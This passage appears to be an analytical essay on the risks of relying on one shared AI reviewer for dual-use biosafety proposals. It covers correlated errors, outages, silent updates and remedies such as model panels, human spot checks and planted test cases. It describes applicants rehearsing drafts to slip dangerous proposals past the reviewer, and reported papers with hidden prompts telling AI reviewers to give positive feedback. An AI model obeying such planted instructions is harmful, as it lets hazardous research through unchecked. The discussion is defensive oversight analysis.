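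*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't afflict every group whose members can act alone. People who know that they may be wrong can be more cautious. A committee that knew 99 others were considering the same plan could demand stronger evidence of safety, but committees usually don't know what others are reviewing, so they can't easily adjust. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting without everyone's consent, and a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

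If only one laboratory needs to succeed to produce a vaccine, sharing a reviewer has the opposite effect. With independent reviewers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless proposals, about 95 of 100 institutions could go ahead. With a shared reviewer that has the same error rate, there is a 5% chance that none could. Nobody would then produce the results that might show the reviewer was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan think a similar problem, the failure to try things that look unpromising, may be the most compelling objection to sharing an algorithm. In their simulations, people tried to learn which of two options was better, and they ended up wrong more often when they all learned from one shared record than when they were split into separate groups.

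### When an applicant can rehearse

The 10% chance of a miss in the example assumes that the applicant submits a proposal without testing it first. An applicant who can test drafts on the reviewer can keep rewording the proposal to look for a version that passes. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 drafts would give a 90% chance that at least one passed. In reality, the drafts would tend to pass or fail together, so the applicant might need many more, but software can read them quickly.

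A determined applicant who had found a weakness in the shared AI reviewer would get a dangerous proposal past it nearly every time, whereas a committee he can't test his proposal on beforehand would miss the danger 10% of the time. If he told other people about the weakness, it would work at all 100 institutions, and the average number of dangerous proposals passed could rise from 10 towards 100.

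Using different reviewers doesn't prevent this, because an applicant could concentrate on the one at his own university. But sharing one reviewer makes the search for tricks more rewarding. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which a trick raises an applicant's score with one evaluator, while genuine improvement raises it with all of them, so the trick is worth more when there is only one evaluator.

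Researchers have already tried to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers, mostly in computer science, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to give positive feedback. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Crouse's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (2025). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such papers. It rejects the defence that the instructions were traps to catch reviewers improperly using AI, because they consistently served the authors' own interests. Some authors, though, may have copied the instructions without much thought.

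Researchers have continued to hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that one was found in a published biomechanics paper, which the publisher has since retracted. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, is similarly pessimistic about the tools' defences.

None of these papers was a biosafety proposal, and hidden text is probably one of the easier tricks to stop. An agency could give the AI reviewer only what a human reader would see, and punish hidden instructions as severely as a false attestation. The agency would find it much harder to stop applicants from describing risky steps in reassuring language. Applicants do this to human committees too, but a committee member may remember last month's more candid draft, and an applicant can't test 22 versions on her in an afternoon.

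Publishing an AI reviewer's instructions, cutoff and exact model version would help prevent officials from quietly changing them, but it would also let anyone with access to that model build a copy and rehearse proposals on it. An agency could instead publish the criteria and its test results, and give the exact settings only to GAO or another outside auditor. The public would then have to trust the auditor, but that seems better than letting applicants practise on a copy.

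### Theft, outages and updates

Funding agencies already store many sensitive proposals. A shared AI reviewer would add a ranked list of the most dangerous ones, with an explanation of which step makes each one dangerous. That list could be more useful to a thief than the proposals themselves, since the thief would no longer have to know what to look for. The national review body, the ITPRB, will create a similar problem because it will receive the hardest cases with detailed assessments of their risks.

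An agency could avoid keeping proposals and analyses in a central store by sending each university a copy of the model to run on its own computers. But the model could then be stolen from many more places, and a thief could privately test a dangerous proposal against it, revising the proposal until the model approved it. Deleting the model's analysis after each decision would leave less to steal, but applicants and auditors need that analysis to challenge mistakes.

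If a shared reviewer stops working, everyone who depends on it has to wait or proceed without it. A one-day outage would hardly matter in a process that takes weeks. A longer one, perhaps because the supplier retired the model or had a dispute with the government, could stop research across the country. Relying on a single national board of human reviewers can cause the same problem. NIH has suspended potential DGOF projects until one such board, the ITPRB, exists.

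Model updates are a more distinctive problem. Three of the four models that Marshall and colleagues re-ran had changed noticeably within weeks. When universities use different reviewers, somebody may notice if one becomes more lenient, because its verdicts will no longer match the others'. If a shared reviewer becomes more lenient, the standard changes at every university on the same day, so comparing them won't reveal it. Human standards can also change everywhere at once, as they did with the executive order of May 2025, but that change was published for researchers to read.

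A national human board shares several of an AI reviewer's weaknesses. It could overlook the same kind of hazard in every proposal, lose many secrets in one theft or delay every applicant. Having several members doesn't fully prevent missed hazards, because a majority can outvote the one person who sees the danger. The board's main advantages are that applicants can't privately test draft proposals on it and that its members usually change one at a time, in public.

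### What the remedies would cost

The most obvious remedy is to use two different models and let either of them flag a proposal. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers make the same mistake. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of hazards, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

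If two models each miss 10% of dangerous proposals and their errors are uncorrelated, 1% of those proposals get past both. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% do, which is more than four times as many but still less than half of what one model misses alone.

Adding a second model would also produce more false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous and each model wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the second model would catch about one more dangerous proposal a year but increase false alarms from 499 to about 790, assuming false alarms overlap as much as misses do. Checking the extra flags would take people about 2,900 hours, at ten hours each.

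Having the models vote would reduce false alarms but discard warnings that only one model gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. The 98.4% is somewhat misleading because, with 15 models, one will sometimes be right by luck. A rule that let any of 15 models stop a proposal would also stop a lot of harmless research.

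It is unclear how an agency should choose the second model. In SynthAVE, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, which suggests choosing a model from a different company. But Kohli found little difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families lowered the correlation but did not reliably reduce shared mistakes, which also depended on each model's accuracy. Even a different kind of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models tended to be wrong in the same places.

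Li and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They replaced at most two models in a panel of five or seven, which made the panel more varied and slightly more accurate. The removed models were among the strongest but largely duplicated one another. However, Li and colleagues knew the right answers when they chose the models, and an agency would have few such answers for dual-use research. It would have to test candidate models on planted hazards and choose two that missed different ones, instead of assuming that two brands would give independent opinions.

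Human checks on a random sample of approved proposals protect better against errors that all the models share. Suppose the AI reviewer can't detect one kind of hazard, which appears in 10 of 10,000 proposals a year, and that a person reading one of these would notice the danger 70% of the time. If people read 5% of the proposals the AI reviewer passes, they have about a 30% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If they read 25%, the chance is about 85%. At ten hours per proposal, the smaller sample would require about three full-time readers and the larger one nearly fifteen.

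One advantage of sharing a reviewer is that if a reader finds that it overlooks a certain kind of hazard, the agency can search for the same mistake at every university and correct it. With separate local committees, someone may find one committee's mistake without the others ever hearing about it.

Planted test cases are a good way to detect unannounced updates to an AI reviewer. Because the reviewer retains nothing from earlier tests, an agency could run the same 20 hazardous proposals every night. If the reviewer normally misses 10% of them and an update raises that to 30%, an alarm set to go off at five or more misses would catch the change on the first night about 76% of the time. It would go off by mistake on about 4% of ordinary nights if the errors on each night were independent of each other. Writing realistic cases and keeping them secret would be the main expense, and secrecy is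 especially hard if the reviewer runs on the supplier's computers.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no answer key. An agency could ask two models, in separate questions, whether an altered bacterium would infect people more easily than the original and whether it would not. A model that answers yes to both is wrong on one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses a model that confidently gets both questions wrong, because its answers are consistent. Depending on the models and the test, this kind of check found 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. Those claims were much simpler than anything in a research proposal, so the check is an easy addition to planted cases but can't replace them.

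An agency could guard against bad updates and outages by moving a few universities to a new version first, comparing its verdicts with the old version's, and keeping the old version ready to run. For some weeks, applicants at different universities would face different reviewers, the inconsistency that a shared reviewer is supposed to remove. The agency would need to run the old version on its own computers, because a backup on the supplier's computers could fail along with the new version. During a longer outage, local committees would have to take over, so they would need regular practice at reviewing proposals without AI.
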